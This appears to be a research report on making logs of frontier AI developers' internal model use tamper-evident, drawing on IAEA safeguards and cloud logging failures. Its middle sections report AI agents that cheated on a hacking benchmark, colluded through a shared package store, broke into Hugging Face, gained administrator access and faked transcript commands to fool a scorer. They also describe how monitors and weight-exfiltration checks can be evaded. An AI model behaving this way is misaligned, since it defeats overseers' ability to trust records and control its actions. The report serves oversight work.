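The camera adds authentication data to its images and encrypts them, so plant staff can't substitute other pictures or view the originals. Tamper-indicating seals protect containers and equipment. One electronic seal sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records every opening. If someone breaks into its housing, the seal erases the keys it uses to authenticate its data. The simplest seals are metal caps with random scratches inside. Inspectors photograph the scratches when they fit a cap,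 and later compare the photographs with the cap they remove.

The handbook stresses that seals provide no physical protection. Plant staff can cut one open, but the next inspector will find it broken.

The host country also controls the building around the camera. Staff can switch off the lights, which makes the pictures inconclusive, so the IAEA developed battery-powered lamps. They could also put a false scene in front of the lens, and the camera would authenticate the picture like any other. The sealed Horizon archive had the same weakness. The IAEA was developing a laser range finder to counter false scenes. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often uses two devices that work differently, so that one trick or fault doesn't defeat both.

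By 2010 more than 230 camera and radiation-monitoring systems were sending data to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. The IAEA collects "state of health" data from them every night, and its software checks for missing or black images, so it can learn of a failure within about a day. But some countries don't allow transmission, so the pictures stay on site until an inspector comes.

### Iran, 2021 to 2026

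In 2015 Iran agreed with six other countries to limit its nuclear programme and accept extra monitoring. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran then abandoned its commitments in stages. It stopped the extra monitoring on 23 February 2021, but two days earlier it had reached a temporary compromise with the IAEA.

The cameras would keep recording for three months, but Iran would withhold the recordings from the IAEA. According to Axios' *UN nuclear watchdog reaches temporary agreement with Iran on inspections* (2021), Iran said it would hand them over if the US lifted its sanctions in that time and would otherwise delete them. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the deal meant inspectors would not "fly blind".

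Iran doesn't seem to have carried out the threat. The IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) describes the data as still under seal in Iran more than a year later, with inspectors servicing the equipment every three months. The IAEA owned the cameras and the seals and could tell whether someone had opened the store, but it had no copy of the pictures and couldn't use them.

The first loss came in June 2021 at Karaj, a workshop that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran removed four cameras and said a drone attack had damaged them. Some of the data disappeared. Iran let the IAEA install new cameras in December, but the IAEA couldn't rule out that the workshop had made parts in the meantime.

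On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it would remove the rest of the extra equipment. Over the next three days, IAEA inspectors took down 27 cameras and two other monitoring devices and locked them away under seal at the sites. About 40 cameras stayed because a separate agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. Twelve weeks later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reported that making up for the gap in monitoring would require Iran to hand over all its own records for that period and the IAEA to verify both those records and the sealed recordings. Even if everything proved accurate, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran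 had.

By September 2025 the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore", according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). A new camera can't show what a workshop made while no camera was there, or where the parts went.

The gap then grew because Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) said that the agency could not give the stockpile's current size or location. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance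 to a tunnel complex where Iran had stored some of this uranium. Iran couldn't withhold those images, but they didn't show what the vehicles were carrying.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026). In November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

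The IAEA knows when its cameras stopped and what they had been watching, and it can report this to governments, but it can't recover the missing record. If the cameras had sent their pictures to Vienna as they took them, the IAEA would at least have all the pictures up to June 2022. A company that streams its logs to an outside party gets this benefit, but it can still stop the recording, as Iran did.

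### Microsoft's missing logs, September 2024

The outside party can also lose records through its own error. Microsoft collects security logs for its cloud customers, and in September 2024 a bug in its internal monitoring software stopped some of the data from reaching its logging platform. Microsoft told customers that the fault lasted from 2 to 19 September and was not related to any security compromise, according to a notice quoted by Business Insider.

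Mitiga's *How missing logs impact cloud security* gives a fuller timeline. The problem began at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, and Microsoft detected it on 5 September. By 19 September Microsoft had a workaround, restarting the software or the servers, but some services had gaps in their logs until 3 October. According to SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability*, a botched fix for another logging problem caused the bug.

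The affected services included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks. Cybersecurity Dive also names Purview and Defender for Cloud. SC Media also lists Azure Monitor, Logic Apps, Healthcare APIs, Trusted Signing, Virtual Desktop and Power Platform.

The services kept running and only some of the logs were lost, so customers had little reason to suspect a problem. If an administrator at one customer had turned off some logging on 4 September, an auditor who found the gap in October could easily have blamed Microsoft's bug.

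To tell the difference, the auditor needs Microsoft to state which logs it lost for that customer and when. The auditor can then compare that statement with the record of configuration changes, if the record survived. A gap that begins an hour before the fault, or that appears in a service the fault didn't affect, needs another explanation.

The auditor also needs to be told about the fault. Slashdot's *Microsoft Says It Lost Weeks of Security Logs* reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont noted that probably only users with administrator rights could see Microsoft's notices. GitHub's warnings about broken streams have the same problem. A provider could let each customer name an outside contact who also receives these notices.

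Counting entries would not catch every fault. According to a notice reproduced in Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024), some of Microsoft's sign-in logs between 19 June and 29 July 2024 lacked the final error result for attempts that used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity. Even if all the entries had arrived, an investigator couldn't have relied on them to see how each attempt ended.

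A second receiver might not have helped in either case. If both receivers get their data from the same faulty collector, both copies have the same gap. The company would need a record from a different source, such as the sign-in history of the application the employee was using.

### Secrecy, cost and theft

Companies may object that an outsider will learn their secrets. Iran made a similar complaint in November 2026, after the US offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran insisted that nobody should disclose, misuse or exploit what the IAEA learns. Iran has an interest in keeping inspectors away, but its nuclear sites have been bombed, so it also has good reason to care who knows where its uranium is.

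The IAEA's general rule is not to give individual countries detailed data from its equipment, and the head of its safeguards department must approve exceptions. A company could demand similar limits on what an audit firm shares. The company could also send names and times unencrypted and encrypt the more sensitive contents. The auditor could then see who did what, but would need the key to investigate why.

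The cost of transmission is a weaker objection. According to the IAEA's handbook, the monthly communication cost of remote monitoring is about the same as that of a home internet connection. Remote monitoring also saves inspectors some visits. People cost far more. In 2022 the IAEA estimated that its extra verification work in Iran would cost €9.8 million a year, including inspectors. A company that streams its logs to an audit firm would probably also spend most of the money on people who read the logs and follow up on gaps.

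A copy held by an outside party can also be stolen. In September 2022 the security company SOCRadar told Microsoft that people could access one of its storage locations without signing in. It held names, email addresses and other business data about Microsoft's dealings with prospective customers. Microsoft secured it quickly and found no sign that anyone had compromised customer accounts or systems (Microsoft, 2022). This wasn't a log archive, but an audit firm that held one could make the same mistake, and probably has fewer security staff than Microsoft.

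The sender's access is easier to limit. GitHub asks S3 customers only for permission to add files to the bucket, so a thief who stole GitHub's key couldn't read the log with it. The thief could upload a false file under an existing name, but with versioning on, S3 would keep the original too. Encryption protects the copies at the receiver as long as the firm doesn't store the key beside them. Readable copies are still worth stealing, so a company should send only the fields that an investigator would need to read without the company's help.

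## What frontier AI developers record about their own use of models

An outside copy of a log preserves only what the company recorded. At frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, much of the activity worth recording happens in-house. Staff use new models before anyone else can, and AI agents write code and run experiments on the company's systems largely by themselves. OpenAI has described in some detail how it monitors this activity, but has said much less about how long it keeps the records and whether its administrators could change them.

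### Misuse by insiders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to them. A few people could also keep exclusive access to a model that surpasses top human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking. The study assumes models far more capable than those available when it was published. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt such a coup.

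Some of the steps towards a coup would look like ordinary work. Lobbying is legal, and finding a flaw in a computer system is the first step to either repairing or exploiting it. Forethought therefore recommends that AI companies log how people use their models, then review patterns across many sessions alongside each user's role and duties. A request to look for weaknesses in a military network would be normal from an engineer hired to secure it but strange from a finance director.

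Models without guardrails are a particular concern in the study, because they will help with harmful requests that the public version refuses. The study suggests making these models available only through a service that logs and monitors their use, or only with permission from several people. Staff often retrain models during research, which can remove guardrails by accident or on purpose, and the study calls for more research on this problem.

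Forethought also suggests hashing a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, as soon as training ends. The company would save the hash in several safe places and regularly check that the weights still match it. These checks would expose later changes to the model, but not a secret loyalty that someone had trained in before the company took the hash. To catch that, Forethought relies on dividing the work among teams, having several people review the code, and letting independent auditors examine the model and its training data.

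These measures have to work against the most senior people in the company, because a chief executive without an administrator's password can still give orders to someone who has one. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but expects this to be harder once they are well established and cheap to run. It also wants companies to tell trusted outsiders who is using their models, for what and with how much computing power, and to let independent auditors verify the information.

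### Misbehaviour by models

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* (2025) for logging even if a company trusts all its employees. He points out that companies use unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse the results of safety tests, so a model could tamper with the code that is supposed to contain it. He compares AI companies to biology labs, where a containment failure can harm people outside the building, rather than to a carmaker that tests a prototype on its own grounds.

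Adler says companies should at least log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of problems such as scheming by the AI, and follow up on anything worrying. Adler expects that, as models improve, companies will also need systems that can intervene while a model is working.

After reviewing public materials, Adler worried that companies left most internal use unmonitored. He advises assuming that a company lacks full visibility into internal use of its models unless it specifically says otherwise. This is a sensible assumption for someone planning for risks, and it gives companies a reason to publish what they do. But a company may monitor internal use without disclosing it.

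Forethought worries mainly about people and Adler mainly about models, so a log that addresses both concerns has to identify the person as well as the agent. If an agent works for six hours on an employee's instructions, an investigator needs to know what the employee asked for and which steps the agent chose on its own.

### What OpenAI says it monitors

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents that its staff use. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor has access to the whole conversation in standard set-ups, including the user's messages, the tools the agent used and their output, and the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). Staff see only the interactions that the monitor flags. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mainly in custom or local set-ups.

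That figure applied only to coding agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training runs it considered riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or other use in which a model had tools. Even a gap of 0.1% could matter if it contained the work of someone trying to avoid attention.

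The August statement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during an evaluation or reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for good results. It requires monitoring of the stronger Astra models whenever they use tools.

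Detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which search the full sequence of actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

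OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say what share of its total computing the monitoring covers.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers of automated monitoring followed by a human response. By then OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Rein and Kaufman had spent three weeks testing the system as it stood on 21 July and found several gaps, which they report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

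OpenAI designed this monitoring mainly to catch misbehaving models, and it may do less about misbehaving people. In long-running internal sessions, the monitor can pause the model and ask the user to take a closer look. According to OpenAI, the user can then let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is reasonable if the model is at fault, but a user who is misbehaving should not be the one to make that decision.

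### What the companies have not disclosed

Monitoring a session also does not guarantee a record of it. A monitor could read a conversation, find nothing wrong and discard it, leaving nothing for an investigator with a new suspicion a year later. In its August statement, OpenAI does not give a retention period or say whether an administrator could alter or delete what the monitors saw. It says only that it is improving how it collects and monitors security logs.

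In mid-August, OpenAI gave outside investigators transcripts of agents' work from as early as 7 July, so it had kept some of these records for more than five weeks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of the model's behaviour based on simulations of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which presumably required stored traffic. But neither case shows how long OpenAI normally keeps such records, or what would happen if an administrator wanted to remove one.

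Other developers' safety policies are also more specific about preventing harm than about keeping logs. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to extend safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These reviews take place before people start using a model and do not record what they do with it afterwards.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard for its new model, Claude Opus 4, but did not require the standard to withstand "sophisticated insiders". It defined them as people who had lasting access to systems that process the model's weights, or who could request more access. An administrator with full rights would have fallen within this exclusion. The standard concerned the theft of weights, so it does not show how Anthropic protected its logs, and the company has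 since revised the policy.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July incident tested how useful OpenAI's records were to outsiders. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed several days of activity by more than a thousand agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

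OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

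The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, so the investigators could tell that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked and less to steal answers. With only a log of actions, the investigators would have had to guess the motive.

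| Subject | What the records established | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | More than 70,000 messages and files on the main board | Whether agents had edited or deleted any before OpenAI copied the board |
| Actions | Most of what the agents on the board did | Activity missing from the transcripts, often because an agent's workspace had been reset |
| Timing | The approximate start and end of each transcript | The exact time of most individual actions |
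| Authenticity | False steps in about 7% of transcripts | Whether subtler falsification went unnoticed |

The missing times made it harder to work out who had influenced whom. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues developed a way to estimate them and tested it against exact times for 20 actions.

They also checked the transcripts for completeness by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and searching the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. They could make these estimates only because the two records came from different systems.

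The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and some developed a way to make a transcript show one command when a different one had run. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. All of these cases were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. Locking or hashing the transcripts afterwards would only have preserved the false steps.

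Keeping the official transcripts away from the agents helped. Agents could edit log files in their own workspaces, but several realised that these were not the authoritative copy. The investigators saw no case of an agent retroactively changing the official transcript.

The message board was less secure. OpenAI said that by 19 July agents had obtained administrator permissions on a cluster of servers that ran the package store, but it did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had made significant changes to the board, partly because they had little reason to, but could not rule it out. A copy taken on 13 July and kept out of the agents' reach would have made it possible to check every message posted up to then. The case also shows that AI agents, as well as people, can hold the administrator access needed to alter a record.

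### How far the investigators relied on OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they requested data from OpenAI, which decided which dates the investigation would cover. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of particular steps in the break-in. After the investigators described the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the board. The second set, which overlapped with the first, led them to expand and revise their findings considerably.

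OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had, but they had no independent record to confirm this, such as hashes that an outside party had saved in July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They praised the company for being forthcoming, and nothing in their account suggests that it hid evidence. A less cooperative company could have given them a much narrower selection without their knowing.

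The records were also hard to analyze. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes in its reviews and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent gave a malicious code change an innocent-looking description, and Sol did not spell out that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

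### Logging rules in the EU

The EU AI Act's explicit logging rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help the police. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation that uses the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for uses like these from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

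Most of a frontier developer's internal use falls outside these articles. An engineer who asks an unreleased model to write code is not normally using a high-risk system, and the act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. If the developer used the model to rank job applicants, it would have to keep logs of that use.

In July 2025, the EU also published a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the act. For the most capable models, the code asks companies to protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves or commit sabotage. It also asks them to keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. A company could do all this without logging every query its staff make.

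### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks. These summaries give the company's view of the danger but don't show who used a model or for what. The law does set a retention period for one kind of record: if a company redacts the documents it publishes, it must keep the redacted information for five years.

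In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. OpenAI still bases its management of the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework, including where its practices go beyond the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. California generally allows 15 days. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

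None of these laws appears to require a tamper-evident record of how a developer's staff and agents use its models. The Illinois audits might create a demand for one, because an auditor checking whether a company followed its own rules needs records the company could not have altered. Incident reporting also depends on good records, because a company can't report misuse within 72 hours if it has no record of it. A deadline that starts when an incident is discovered puts little pressure on a company that doesn't look for incidents.

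### A court order to keep conversations

A court can also force a company to keep records that it would normally delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's conversations with users as evidence of how the model reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

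OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. It objected that the order undermined its users' privacy, but a district judge rejected its challenge in June. OpenAI said it would keep the data in a separate, secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from keeping their data at all.

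The parties later agreed to end the arrangement, and the judge approved this in October 2025. OpenAI no longer had to save data deleted after 26 September, except data from accounts that the news organisations had identified. It still had to keep what it had already saved.

The order therefore lasted about four and a half months for most users and could not bring back anything deleted before it began. It also left the logs with OpenAI. If an administrator had destroyed some of them, the company could have faced court penalties, but only if someone noticed that they were missing. The order did not apply to what OpenAI's own staff and agents did with unreleased models, because the newspaper's case concerned what ChatGPT told its users.

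## What a trustworthy record of frontier-model use would need

A trustworthy record of how a frontier developer's own staff and agents use its models would have to prevent or reveal tampering, even by an administrator with full rights over the developer's cloud. The earlier incidents and designs suggest seven requirements, and no frontier developer has publicly described a record that meets all of them.

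### A gateway for every request

A log is complete only if no request can reach the model without creating an entry. On Amazon Bedrock, a company can stop recording who queried a model just by moving to a newer endpoint. At OpenAI, the coding-agent traffic that escaped monitoring came mainly from custom or local setups.

A model gateway prevents requests from bypassing the log. It is a single service that every request must pass through, whether it comes from a person, an agent, a safety test or a training run. The servers that hold the model's weights reject requests from anywhere else, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates.

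Telling a model to require approval before any dangerous action doesn't work. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) gave three language models this instruction and had them judge 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, because an agent working alone could approve its own request.

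An administrator with full rights could reconfigure the model servers to accept requests that bypass the gateway. Preventing this requires that any change to the servers' software have the consent of someone the administrator doesn't control. For example, the developer could encrypt the weights and have an outside party release the key only to servers whose hardware reports an approved version of the software. Apple's Private Cloud Compute relies on similar hardware reports.

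*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that records the actions of AI agents. The system doesn't guarantee a complete record, because it misses any action that bypasses it. The paper suggests adding hardware reports, which would make a bypass harder, but someone who stole the key used to sign the reports could still fake one.

Research makes a trustworthy record harder to keep because staff who train models have to work with the weights directly. Each retrained copy is also a new model that needs to go behind the gateway.

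### Copies of the weights elsewhere

The gateway can't record requests to a copy of the model on another machine. One way to look for such copies is to compare the computing time a company used with the time its logged requests should have taken. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this method, compute accounting, for treaties that limit large training runs. The operator shows how its chips spent enough of their time that too little is left for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts for the work chips do. An operator could add up these receipts to show what the chips did not do.

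Suppose a developer sets aside 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, for internal use. They provide 24,000 GPU-hours a day, and the logged requests account for 21,600 of them. The remaining 2,400 hours are equivalent to 100 GPUs running all day. Idle time and failed jobs might explain most of this gap. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a GPU in a large cluster produces 2,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 100 GPUs could produce about 17 billion tokens in a day.

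A 10% gap in compute accounting might be acceptable under a treaty on huge training runs, but it is far too large for catching misuse by a few people. A single server with eight GPUs would be only 0.8% of the total and might be enough to run a secret copy for a small group. Such accounting limits unlogged use but can't rule out small amounts of it. The developer therefore also needs to keep the weights on as few machines as possible and log every time they are copied.

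The figures for computing time usually come from software that the administrator controls. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a physical alternative by clamping a probe to one GPU's power supply and recording the current for 23.4 hours. A detector fitted only to permitted work (answering requests and sitting idle) caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

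The detector fails if the operator cheats while the verifier is recording the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training. Kimpson also tested the detector on training rather than on unlogged queries, which probably draw current much like logged ones. The probe could measure how long a chip was busy, but someone would still have to compare that with the log.

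Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the data centre's cables instead, with a device that hashes all traffic in and out. An outside verifier receives only the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them for checking in a secure facility. The device could expose someone who sent the model's weights out openly, but that person could instead hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers, a few bits at a time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this by checking whether answers vary more than the model's legitimate randomness allows.

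Even with that check, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an attacker who controlled every answer from a 200,000-GPU cluster could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They have not yet built the device, and it would not help if the building had another, unmonitored connection.

### A person behind every agent

An entry that Fujitsu's staff inserted in the Horizon archive could look like the branch's own. AI agents create a similar problem on a larger scale, because one employee can start an agent that starts many others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. It argues that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, and finds that few documented systems reliably support this from end to end.

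Suppose userxyz asks an agent to repair some code. The agent starts a second agent, which queries a model and deletes a file. The log entry for the deletion should identify both agents and userxyz, and record what userxyz had authorised. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format does this by storing the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the entry in which it made the request, and the limits of the authority it passed on. An investigator can follow the hashes back to userxyz.

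When an agent runs on a schedule, the log entry should name the person responsible for the schedule, and someone else has to take over that responsibility when the person leaves. The name shows only who started the work, so the log also has to record what the agent decided at each step.

A trustworthy record also needs to show exactly what a person approved. In an early version of Jing's system, an agent could get approval for one file, swap in another and run it. This swap deleted a decoy file in two of seven tests. Jing fixed this by hashing the file at approval and checking the hash again before running it. A log can identify the approved file by storing this hash.

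An administrator can issue new credentials in a colleague's name, so each employee should sign requests with a key on a device they carry. Someone outside the administrator's control should receive a record whenever the company issues or replaces a key.

### What each entry has to fix

A standard CloudTrail entry leaves out the conversation. A trustworthy entry needs the full prompt and answer, the exact version of the model, the system instructions the model received before the prompt, and the tools the model could use. The model version matters because some internal copies have no guardrails.

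With a little more information, an auditor can check an answer by running the request again. The rerun can give a slightly different result, though, because chips round differently depending on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got results identical to the last bit by keeping the same chip type, software versions, number format, way of splitting the model across GPUs, and number of requests processed together. The only exceptions were some low-level programs that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

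Most of these settings rarely change, so logging them adds little overhead. The number of requests processed together varies, but storing it takes only one integer per step. Cankaya also reproduced GPU results on ordinary processors, mostly with parts of a small model, so an auditor may not need the developer's type of chip.

If an administrator replaced an answer in the log, rerunning the recorded prompt on the recorded model would give a different answer. A match shows that the model gives that answer to that prompt, but not who sent the prompt or whether other requests are missing from the log. The developer also has to keep every old version of the model that an auditor might want to check, and protect each one from theft.

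Whether to record a model's reasoning is disputed. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on the agents' reasoning to work out their motive. A frontier developer has much less excuse to leave reasoning out, because it owns its models and needs nobody's permission to log it.

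### Recording the request before releasing the answer

Logging software often releases an answer immediately and writes the log entry in the background. If the machine crashes in between, the log has no record of an answer the user already received. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that can save the entry to disk before issuing a signed receipt. If it can't save an entry, it stops instead of continuing with a gap in the log.

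Beshane measured how much waiting for the disk slowed the prototype on an Apple M4 Pro processor. Without waiting, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting cut this to about 242 a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. The test used a simple rule-checking program in place of a language model. A model often takes seconds to answer, so few users would notice the extra delay.

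When an answer appears word by word, the gateway can save the request before the model starts, then save each part of the answer before showing it.

A log can also lose entries when several programs write to it at once. Jing found that two simultaneous writers lost 9.66% of records, four lost 21.93% and eight lost 31.32%. Making the writers take turns and forcing each record onto the disk reduced the loss to zero, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The same system had recorded everything in Jing's main test, which processed one case at a time, so a company that tested its log with a single user could easily believe it was complete.

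### Checkpoints that leave the company

These three systems make different assumptions about the people who run them. Jing assumes the attacker is the AI agent, which can't reach the log. Beshane trusts the computer, its software and its signing keys, and says the prototype can't withstand someone with root access who replaces all of them together. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an attacker takes over the recorder at some point, and try to protect what it recorded before then.

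| System | Main measurements | What a full-rights administrator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Beshane's receipts | About 242 saved entries a second | Replace the log, the keys and the program that checks them |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry | Skip or invent new entries |
| Jing's four-role system | No loss with up to eight writers, after the repair | Edit the log, which is off limits only to the agent |

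Of the three, only Agent Flight Recorder sends its checkpoints to an outside record, a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits but missed a change to the final entry. It exposed none of the attempts to show different people different versions of the log, while comparing the log with the blockchain exposed all of them.

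Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing a checkpoint every minute would cost about $1,200 a year on a cheaper blockchain built on top of Ethereum, and about $3.6 million on Ethereum itself. They accept that a transparency log may be simpler and cheaper when the parties agree in advance on whom to trust. A developer that can agree on a group of witnesses with its auditor and regulator doesn't need either blockchain.

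### Someone who reads the record and can act

Witnesses can prove that nobody rewrote a log, but someone still has to read the entries to judge whether a user should have been asking a model about weaknesses in a military network. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that internal auditors check a developer's safeguards and report to the board instead of the managers they examine. They would test, among other things, whether logging captures the interactions it should and whether alarms lead to a response.

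Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees only | Sensitive data stays inside the company | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
| Outside firm only | Looks more independent and is quick to set up | More secrets leave the company, and the firm knows its systems less well |
| A permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise | Harder to coordinate |

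They favour the mixed arrangement for its flexibility. It also lets a company restrict its most sensitive material to the head of audit, but outsiders may then have to rely on what employees tell them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect the underlying evidence directly. If an administrator had altered that evidence, the alteration might have misled the employees who answered too.

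Annual audits are normal in most industries but too slow for this purpose. AWS's Event history keeps events for only 90 days, so an auditor who checks it once a year would miss most of that year's events. Gomez and colleagues recommend adding continuous automated checks, as well as quick six-to-eight-week reviews when a new risk appears.

Internal auditors are still employees, so a chief executive who dominates the board could dismiss one. The auditor therefore needs a direct line to someone outside the company, such as a regulator, who should hear promptly if the company removes the auditor or cuts off their access.

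### A worked design

Suppose a developer's staff and agents make 2 million requests a day. An outside custodian, such as an audit firm, keeps encrypted copies of the entries in locked storage. When userxyz sends a query at 14:32, the following happens:

1. The gateway checks the signature from userxyz's personal device, encrypts the request and sends it to the custodian.
2. The custodian stores the request and returns a signed confirmation. The model server won't start without it.
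3. The model answers. The gateway sends an encrypted copy of the answer to the custodian and waits for a second confirmation before showing the answer to userxyz.
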